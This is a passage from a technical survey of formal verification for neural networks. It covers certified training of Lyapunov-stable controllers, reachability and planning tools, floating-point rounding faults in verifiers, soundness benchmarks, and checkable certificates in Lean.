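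Even when the search finds no more violations, the verifier may need hours to complete the proof, because it has to bound whole boxes of states while training uses individual points. The method also needs a good initialization, often a controller from classical control theory. Without one, counterexamples can accumulate faster than training removes them.

### Training on the bounds

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains controllers on the verifier's own bounds, as in certified training of classifiers. A controller needs a guarantee on the whole box of states, rather than only in a small ball around each image as a classifier does, and a single bound over the box would be extremely loose. The method therefore divides the box into smaller ones and keeps dividing them during training.

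In the example from the last section, let the next state be kx, with V = x² and κ = 0.1. The condition k²x² − 0.9x² ≤ 0 holds whenever |k| is at most 0.949. On [0.5, 1], however, interval arithmetic gives the upper bound k² − 0.225, which is positive for k = 0.5. Counterexample training would find no violation and leave k unchanged. Training on the bound lowers k below 0.474, and then one pass proves the condition on this range.

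This makes the controller more aggressive than stability requires, and splitting the range reduces the excess. Cutting it at 0.75 gives two parts that require k to be at most 0.632 and 0.712, so any k up to 0.632 satisfies both.

Shi and colleagues start from a grid of boxes and use auto_LiRPA to compute an upper bound on the violation in each. After every epoch, they halve each box whose bound is still positive, along the side that gives the lowest total loss for the two halves. The loss also includes a small term for violations found by gradient search, and another that enlarges the level set when too few sampled states lie inside it. At the end, they pass the final boxes to α,β-CROWN so that the verifier doesn't repeat the same splits.

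The table compares this method with the controllers of Yang and colleagues on discrete-time systems. It lists the volume of the certified region, and the verification times for training on bounds include reuse of the training boxes.

| System | State variables | Volume, counterexamples | Volume, bounds | Training, counterexamples | Training, bounds | Verification, counterexamples | Verification, bounds |
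|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 12.4 min | 3.3 min | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 6.26 | 12.23 | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.29 | 54.39 | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.1 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with distance sensor | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

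Training on bounds moves much of the work from verification to training. For the six-variable quadrotor, the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the certified region is 16 times larger. For the eight-variable quadrotor, the total time fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. Without the training boxes, the verifier did not finish the eight-variable proof in 12 hours.

The method also trained a controller for the six-variable aircraft model, on which DITL's training had failed with its corrected code. Verification took 16 seconds.

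The number of boxes is the main computational burden. For the six-variable quadrotor, it grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training. About 4% of the boxes still had a positive bound at the end, and α,β-CROWN examined 154 million boxes to finish the proof. For the eight-variable system, it examined 2.7 billion. If the verifier fails, the user can continue training, but Shi and colleagues expect that this won't help when the state has too many dimensions. They suggest splitting the ranges of internal neurons as well as the input box.

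### Learning where the region ends

In both methods the user chooses the box in advance, and a poor choice limits the certified region. In the 2025 paper that introduced the band between two level sets, Li and colleagues let the box grow during training. They rely on Zubov's theorem, which characterises the true region of attraction by a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the region's edge. One such function is

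W(x) = tanh( a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt )

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, the integral runs over all future time, and a and p are positive constants. A trajectory that converges quickly has a finite integral, so W is below 1. One that never converges has an infinite integral, so W equals 1.

For the system ẋ = x³ − x, with a = 1 and p = 2, this gives W = x²/(2 − x²). W reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the exact edges of the region of attraction.

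The first training stage fits V to such a function while training the controller. Simulating each trajectory until it converges would take too long, so Li and colleagues simulate a short stretch (0.01 seconds can be enough) and use V at its end point to estimate the rest of the integral.

The first stage of training draws one batch of states from inside the current estimate of the region and another from states where V is close to 1. Random sampling would not give this mix. For the cart balancing a pole, the final region takes up less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random states would lie outside it. The training box expands to include the farthest states that convergent trajectories visit. The second stage removes the remaining violations with counterexample-guided training.

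An ablation on the cart-pole system and the six-variable quadrotor showed that both stages matter. With only the second stage, or with random sampling in the first stage, no run passed even a test on simulated trajectories. With only the first stage, every run passed the trajectory test, but none passed a gradient search for violations. With both stages, every cart-pole run led to a formal proof.

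The next table gives average volumes over five training runs per method, with the percentage of successful runs in brackets. The two-stage method works in continuous time and the others in discrete time.

| System | State variables | Counterexamples (Yang and colleagues) | Bounds (Shi and colleagues) | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 1.36 (80%) | 20.2 (80%) | 57.6 (100%) |
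| Double integrator | 2 | 18.2 (60%) | 130 (60%) | 303 (100%) |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 70.6 (100%) | 488 (80%) | 2,947 (100%) |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | not run | 0.93 (20%) | 306 (100%) |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 2.33 (100%) | 44.5 (80%) | 6.6 million (100%) |

The quadrotor volumes are based on a gradient search that found no violation, not on a proof. The ratio of about 150,000 between the last two columns corresponds to a factor of only about 7 in each of six dimensions.

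Continuous-time systems remain hard to verify even with better training. The cart-pole proof took α,β-CROWN 21 hours, and dReal returned no result on that system. Verification times often can't be compared with those of sum-of-squares methods. These methods prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, so they generally need polynomial dynamics and certificates. They can't handle the quadrotor's distance sensor, because its readings are not a polynomial function of the state.

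Barrier functions can be trained in the same loop of learner and verifier. Vertovec and colleagues supply only the verifier, which divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions), computes bounds for the barrier condition on all of them in parallel, and subdivides those where the bounds are too loose.

### Reachable sets over a fixed horizon

If a controller only has to reach a goal within a set time and avoid obstacles on the way, it needs no certificate function. CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, works on the unrolled graph described earlier.

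To relax a function of several state variables as one node, such as speed times the cosine of heading, it starts from a grid of points p with values L(p), chosen so that linear interpolation between them stays below the function. For any slope vector a, the algorithm computes

b = minimum over all grid points of ( L(p) − a·p )

The plane a·x + b then lies below the interpolated surface at every grid point, and therefore also between them. Any slope a gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can tune a, as it does for ReLU. In a test on a wheeled vehicle, relaxing each elementary operation separately gave a reachable set with 3.3 times less volume but took seven times as long.

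Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural control systems. The required property is false in four of them, so they compared only the computation of reachable sets. CLIPPER solved 10 problems, CORA 8, and immrax, a JAX library for interval analysis, 7. CROWN-Reach, which uses α,β-CROWN for the controller but analyses the dynamics separately, solved 4, as did two tools based on integer programming. The table shows running times in seconds for a selection. A dash means the tool failed or its result was too loose.

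| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Wheeled vehicle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Navigation, first network | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Airplane (property false) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

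CORA produced the smallest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER reports each reachable set as a box, which fits badly when the true set rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns. CLIPPER then needs more splits and time. No tool solved the twelve-variable quadrotor problem or a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables.

### Planning with lower bounds

A controller can also choose its actions by optimisation. In model predictive control, it uses a model of the system to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. If the model is a neural network, the cost can have many local minima, and gradient descent may stop at a poor one.

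In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN for this problem. The graph takes the whole action sequence as input and returns the total cost. Branch-and-bound divides the box of possible sequences into parts. For each part, bound propagation computes a lower bound on the cost of every sequence in it, and gradient search finds an actual sequence and its cost. The solver discards any part whose lower bound is above the lowest cost found so far in any part.

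For example, suppose there is a single action u between −2 and 2, with the cost

(u² − 1)² + 0.3u

This function has valleys near u = 1 and u = −1. Gradient descent from u = 1.5 stops in the first valley, at a cost of 0.294. A search from several starting points also finds the second, where the cost is −0.305. Interval arithmetic gives these lower bounds:

| Range of u | Lower bound on the cost | Decision |
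|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0 | discard |
| [−1, 0] | −0.30 | discard |
| [−1.5, −1] | −0.45 | keep |
| [−2, −1.5] | 0.96 | discard |

Only one range is left, and no action can give a value below −0.45. The best action found is therefore at most 0.145 worse than the optimum, a bound that a gradient method alone would not provide. Further splits would tighten this bound, and the user can stop when it is small enough.

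The number of inputs is the number of actions per step times the number of steps, so long plans are hard to split. Twenty steps with two motors give 40 inputs, and halving each input's range once produces about 10¹² boxes. *BaB-ND* (2024) adapts the branching, bounding and search steps of neural network verifiers to these planning problems. It outperformed planners based on random sampling on long tasks in which a robot pushes objects, and it controlled a real robot.

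*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines sampling with bounds in a JAX library that computes differentiable reachable sets. Shen and Chou use the library to train system models and controllers whose reachable sets stay tight, and to refine sampled plans by gradient descent. They report planning fast enough for practical online use, with certified reachable sets under bounded uncertainty. Their evaluations include hardware tests and problems with up to 72 dimensions.

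### What the guarantees leave out

All these proofs concern a mathematical model, and the physical system may behave differently. Even approximating continuous motion with time steps can make an unstable system look stable. Take the system ẋ = x + u, and let the controller set u = −4.8x every 0.5 time units and hold it in between. The simplest discrete model, x + 0.5(x + u), multiplies the state by −0.9 at each step, so V = x² proves that the model is stable. The continuous system multiplies the state by −1.47 over the same interval and diverges. Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues use much shorter steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds, which makes such errors smaller, but their proofs still don't cover them.

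The usual way to account for model error is to add a disturbance to the graph and prove the condition for every value in the disturbance's range, as in the last section. The proof holds for the real system if the model's error always stays within that range. Engineers have to establish the range from measurements or physical arguments, and a wider range makes the proof harder and the guarantee weaker.

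State dimension is a harder limit to overcome. The largest system among the Lyapunov proofs above has eight state variables, four of which are estimation errors, while a humanoid robot has dozens. Shen and Chou's 72-dimensional results show that bounds can be useful in much higher dimensions, but a reachable set over a short planning horizon is a weaker guarantee than convergence from a whole region.

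Little of this work covers controllers that use cameras. Yang and colleagues verified a controller whose only observations are six distance readings, and they leave images to future work. A proof for a camera-based controller would need a function that gives the image for every state, including lighting and background. One could train a network to generate the images, but the proof would then cover only images that the network can produce.

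Certified regions can also be much smaller than the true ones, so a state outside a certified region may still be safe. The two-stage results suggest that earlier regions were small largely because of how researchers trained the controllers and chose the boxes. For the eight-variable quadrotor, Shi and colleagues certified a region that fills about 0.1% of the box they analysed, though in eight dimensions a box with sides 43% as long would have the same volume.

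There is little public evidence that these methods are used in practice. Yang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and the tutorial by Li and colleagues all cite safety-critical applications as motivation, but none names a deployed controller that relies on such a proof. The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 came from an early prototype. The closest examples are laboratory experiments with robots, in *BaB-ND* and by Shen and Chou. Companies may use these methods without publishing the fact.

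## Rounding errors, software faults and checked certificates

The soundness theorem for bound propagation assumes exact real arithmetic and correct rules. The program that computes a bound uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, and its thousands of lines of code may contain mistakes. It also works on a traced graph, which may differ from the deployed model. Any of these differences can produce a false proof, even though the theorem is correct.

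### How rounding can break a bound

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 apart, so a computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Now let x lie in [0, 1] and compute

f(x) = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic f(x) equals x, so its maximum is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, interval bound propagation computes the upper limit of the sum as 16,777,216 and then subtracts the same number, giving an upper bound of 0. A verifier using this bound would conclude that f(x) is always below 0.5, which is false at x = 1.

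At x = 1, a deployed program that adds and subtracts in the order above returns 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. If a compiler cancels the two constants first, the program returns 1 in both. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a 64-bit version of this example with the constant 2⁵³, and stresses that rounding errors depend on the order of operations as well as on the precision. A proof about the real-valued function therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the deployed program.

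Trained networks rarely contain constants this large, and the usual errors are much smaller. A single 32-bit operation is off by at most about one part in 17 million, but concretization for a colour image adds 3,072 terms, and the errors can accumulate. If the absolute values of the terms add up to 10, the worst-case error is about 0.002. The actual error is usually far smaller because errors partly cancel. An error of 0.002 is too small to change the sign of a lower bound of 0.5 on a classification margin, but it could change the sign of a lower bound of 0.0001.

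### Directed rounding

Interval arithmetic can guarantee sound results on a computer by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. In the example, the upper limit of the sum becomes 16,777,218 and the final bounds become [0, 2], which are sound but looser than the exact range.

Directed rounding is hard to do on a GPU with ordinary tensor software. Matrix multiplication runs as one optimised routine that rounds to the nearest number, and PyTorch has no setting for changing the rounding direction. Doing each addition separately would lose most of the speed that makes GPU verification practical.

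Most verifiers therefore don't control rounding. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees hold "modulo floating-point rounding", and that the same is true of existing state-of-the-art tools. In their 2026 workshop paper *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot name PyRAT as one of the few exceptions. PyRAT uses directed rounding on a CPU, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch and loses this protection. Some incomplete tools, including the original DeepPoly, also round outwards. To become complete, such tools usually call an integer programming solver, which may not control rounding.

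Tsao and Talbot built JET, a solver that does directed rounding on a GPU. It treats each operation as a constraint between intervals and splits the input box. They compared it with four other verifiers on nine of the 100 instances in the competition benchmark that encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks. They switched off the gradient searches for counterexamples, so each tool had to rely on its solver, and limited each instance to five minutes.

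| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU with directed rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five wrong answers were supposed proofs of properties that have counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot attribute them to rounding, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and nine instances are very few. The benchmark is also unusually sensitive to small errors, because in the 3-SAT construction from the first section a solution makes the output reach its threshold exactly, so a tiny error could change the answer. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had made no mistakes on this benchmark in 2025 with their competition settings, which add gradient search and an integer programming solver.

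Directed rounding greatly slowed PyRAT because the processor has to keep switching between rounding up and rounding down. JET avoids wrong answers, but its plain intervals are too loose for most of the instances.

Integer programming solvers also make rounding errors. Tsao and Talbot compared the solver Gurobi with IBEX, which uses directed rounding, on a system of six equations with sines and cosines. Three of Gurobi's six values fell about 10⁻¹⁴ outside the intervals that IBEX found to contain the solution. An error that small would matter only for a property with almost no margin.

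### Attacks through rounding

Attackers can also exploit rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes two such attacks. The first efficiently searches a trained network for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results. The second constructs a network's architecture and weights so that an incomplete verifier gives a wrong result.

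In the function f above, adding and subtracting a large constant hides the input from a 32-bit interval computation. The second attack is possible because a malicious supplier could hide unwanted behaviour in the same way. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model every floating-point operation accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own computation. Rounding is therefore a greater concern for a user who verifies a network from an untrusted source than for one who trained the network.

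### Hidden counterexamples

False proofs can have causes other than rounding, and they can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property of a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems in the use of an external solver.

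In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small networks on random data with 10 to 75 inputs and two classes. For half of the examples, they picked a point near the edge of the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it. Adversarial training on the same examples removed counterexamples that a gradient search would easily find.

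The two goals conflict, so the training needed two adjustments. The loss requires only a small margin in favor of the wrong class at the planted point, because a large margin would make the point easier to find. The adversarial part of the loss reuses the perturbations from the last 300 epochs so that the network does not forget them.

Zhou and colleagues kept only the planted points that neither a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps nor a second suite of attacks could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks they measured, the points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly. The benchmark also contains ordinary examples, so a tool's developers can't assume that every property is false.

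The table shows how many of the false properties each tool reported as proved within 100 seconds. It includes only networks on which at least one tool failed. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have two numbers, the first for splitting neurons and the second for splitting the input box.

| Network, radius, number of inputs | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
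| Average pooling, 0.2, 75 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 0.5, 25 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 0.2, 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 0.2, 25 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 0.2, 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The errors on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, which both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. Average pooling replaces each window of values with its mean, and the stride is the distance the window moves between outputs. The library computed bounds as if the stride always equaled the width of the window, so it gave unsound bounds without a warning on networks where the two differ. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi.

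The pooling fault also shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT confirmed each other's false proofs because they share a library.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although neither supports the vision transformers. A tool that often times out also has fewer chances to make a false claim. On the networks with one convolution, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary examples and α,β-CROWN proved 45%.

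### Wrong answers in the competition

Kaulen and colleagues describe a version of SoundnessBench used in the 2025 competition. Every property in it has a counterexample, so a claimed proof likely indicates a fault. Results are therefore easy to score, but developers know the right answers in advance, which the original mix of examples was meant to prevent. α,β-CROWN still erred on this benchmark in 2026, although its own team had proposed it.

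Ladner and colleagues include both false proofs and claimed counterexamples that are missing or invalid, such as Agate's, in the competition's totals of wrong answers.

Rounding also affects competition scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, which changes the problem. Suppose the input x lies in [0, 1] and the property is x < 1.00005. The property is true, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00008 would count as a counterexample. Two tools could then give opposite answers, and the organisers would have to accept both.

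In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran each counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and checked the outputs. A tool got full points even if the outputs met the conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but the organisers didn't use such counterexamples to penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also subject to rounding, so counterexamples very close to the boundary remain ambiguous.

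### Testing a bound

The simplest test is to run the model on points of the perturbation set and check that every output lies within the computed bounds. Applying the same test to intermediate values helps locate a faulty rule. ACT, one of the 2026 competitors, includes such a comparison in its verifier.

Testing a bound at random points catches only large faults. Suppose a faulty program gives an upper bound of 50 for the sum of 100 inputs, each in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is 100, but random sums typically lie within 6 of zero, so a million samples would almost certainly stay below 50. The coefficients of the linear bound are all 1, so its largest value is at the corner where every input is 1. Running the model at that corner would expose the fault, as would a gradient search. SoundnessBench shows the limit of such tests, since millions of search steps failed to find its counterexamples.

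Comparing two bounding methods can also reveal mistakes. If IBP gives a value the range [0, 2] and CROWN gives it [2.5, 3], at least one is wrong, because both ranges must contain the true values. Overlapping ranges don't prove that either is right. These comparisons need a small allowance for rounding, since a gap of 10⁻⁶ between ranges in 32-bit arithmetic is not evidence of a fault.

α,β-CROWN also runs in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller. If a bound hardly changes, rounding probably had little effect on it. A rerun doesn't help with programming mistakes, which affect both precisions equally.

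### Certificates that a small program can check

A stronger remedy is to make the verifier export a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. The verifier can then be as complex as necessary, because a mistake in it can only produce a certificate that fails the check.

Linear programs have simple certificates. Suppose the constraints are x ≤ 1 and y − x ≤ 1, and a solver returns 3 as an upper bound on x + y. The certificate is a list of nonnegative multipliers, here 2 and 1. Twice the first constraint plus the second gives x + y ≤ 3, which confirms the bound. Multipliers can also prove that a part of a split problem is empty, by combining its constraints into a contradiction. For example, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 add up to 0 ≤ −1.

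*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses certificates of this type with exact fractions, so the check involves no rounding. Checking takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraint matrix and the length of the fractions. The result doesn't depend on the tolerances of the solver that found the multipliers.

### How TorchLean checks bounds

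TorchLean, the Lean library described earlier, applies this idea to whole computational graphs. An outside program produces a file with claimed bounds for each node. Lean then goes through the graph in order and recomputes each node's bounds from those of its inputs. For interval certificates, it accepts a claimed range if it contains the whole recomputed range and rejects it otherwise.

The table applies this rule to the toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 with x in [0, 1], using made-up claims.

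| Node | Claimed range | Recomputed from the claimed input range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2x − 1 | [−1.1, 1.1] | [−1, 1] | accepted |
| r = ReLU(t) | [0, 1.2] | [0, 1.1] | accepted |
| output = r + 3 | [3, 4] | [3, 4.2] | rejected |

The last claim is true, since the exact output range is [3, 4], but it doesn't follow from the range claimed for r. The checker can therefore reject true bounds, which is safe but makes it less precise. George and colleagues prove in Lean that if every node passes, each range contains its node's true values. The proof goes through the graph node by node, like the soundness proof for bound propagation.

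A second format covers results in the style of α,β-CROWN. The file contains intervals, linear bounds, ReLU slopes and optional labels that mark a ReLU as always on or always off. Lean accepts such a label only if the interval confirms it. It then recomputes the linear bounds and requires them to match those in the file after rounding both to a fixed grid. Finally, it checks that the output bounds imply the property.

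A proof that splits the input set needs a certificate for each part and a check that the parts cover the whole set. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of parts. For the six-variable quadrotor in the previous section, α,β-CROWN examined 154 million boxes, so a certificate of this type would be very large.

### What TorchLean covers

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph and its operations | defined in Lean |
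| Interval bounds | proved sound for a supported set of operations |
| Linear bounds | proved for a subset; other operations use looser bounds or are unsupported in the strongest theorems |
| Translation of a TorchLean model into the graph | proved for simple forward programs |
| α,β-CROWN and other outside tools | not trusted; Lean checks their output |
| 32-bit arithmetic | modelled bit by bit in Lean |
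| Agreement of a real processor with that model | assumed |

The operations include linear layers, matrix multiplication, addition, ReLU, tanh, softmax, 2D convolution and sums, but not all have a proved linear relaxation. Loops need a fixed number of steps, and branches cannot depend on the data.

George and colleagues tested small examples. One was a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs and 10 outputs. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 of the 360 for changes of up to 0.02. Each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average. They also tested 30 properties of fully connected digit classifiers in the competition's format.

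| Method | Properties proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.1 |
| Lean, CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.6 |
| Lean, CROWN with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.2 |
| Outside α-CROWN on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.7 |

The seven extra properties in the last row do not count as Lean-checked. Importing the slopes made the check faster but proved nothing new. George and colleagues suggest that further gains need better intermediate bounds or splits.

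The Lean rows in this table also depend on the computer's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which Lean can't reason about, so they rule out many programming mistakes but not rounding errors. Lean's own model of 32-bit numbers supports intervals with directed rounding, but computing with it is very slow. One training step for a controller with layers of 100 neurons took 1,212 seconds in this model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

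The floating-point standard largely leaves the results of functions such as the exponential and tanh to software libraries, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. TorchLean can call Arb, a library that returns intervals guaranteed to contain the true values of these functions, but Lean does not check Arb's results.

### Before relying on a bound

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false bound. For research on how a network behaves, the first three steps below are usually enough.

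1. Compare the traced graph with the deployed model on many inputs, using the precision and software of the real system. Include inputs that take different branches in the code.
2. Attack the claimed bound with gradient search, starting some of the runs at the extreme points of the linear bound. Check the ranges of internal values as well as the output.
3. Compute the bound again in 64-bit arithmetic, and compare it with IBP.
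4. Require a margin. Prove that the output exceeds a chosen positive number, not just zero, and make that number much larger than any difference seen in steps 1 and 3.
5. Test unusual layers and settings separately, on networks small enough to solve exactly, and use a current version of the library. The pooling fault affected only one combination of settings.
6. Confirm important results with a verifier that does not share the same bounding code.
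7. If a wrong answer could injure someone, use directed rounding or a checked certificate where the network is small enough. Otherwise, treat the bound as strong evidence and keep other safeguards in place.
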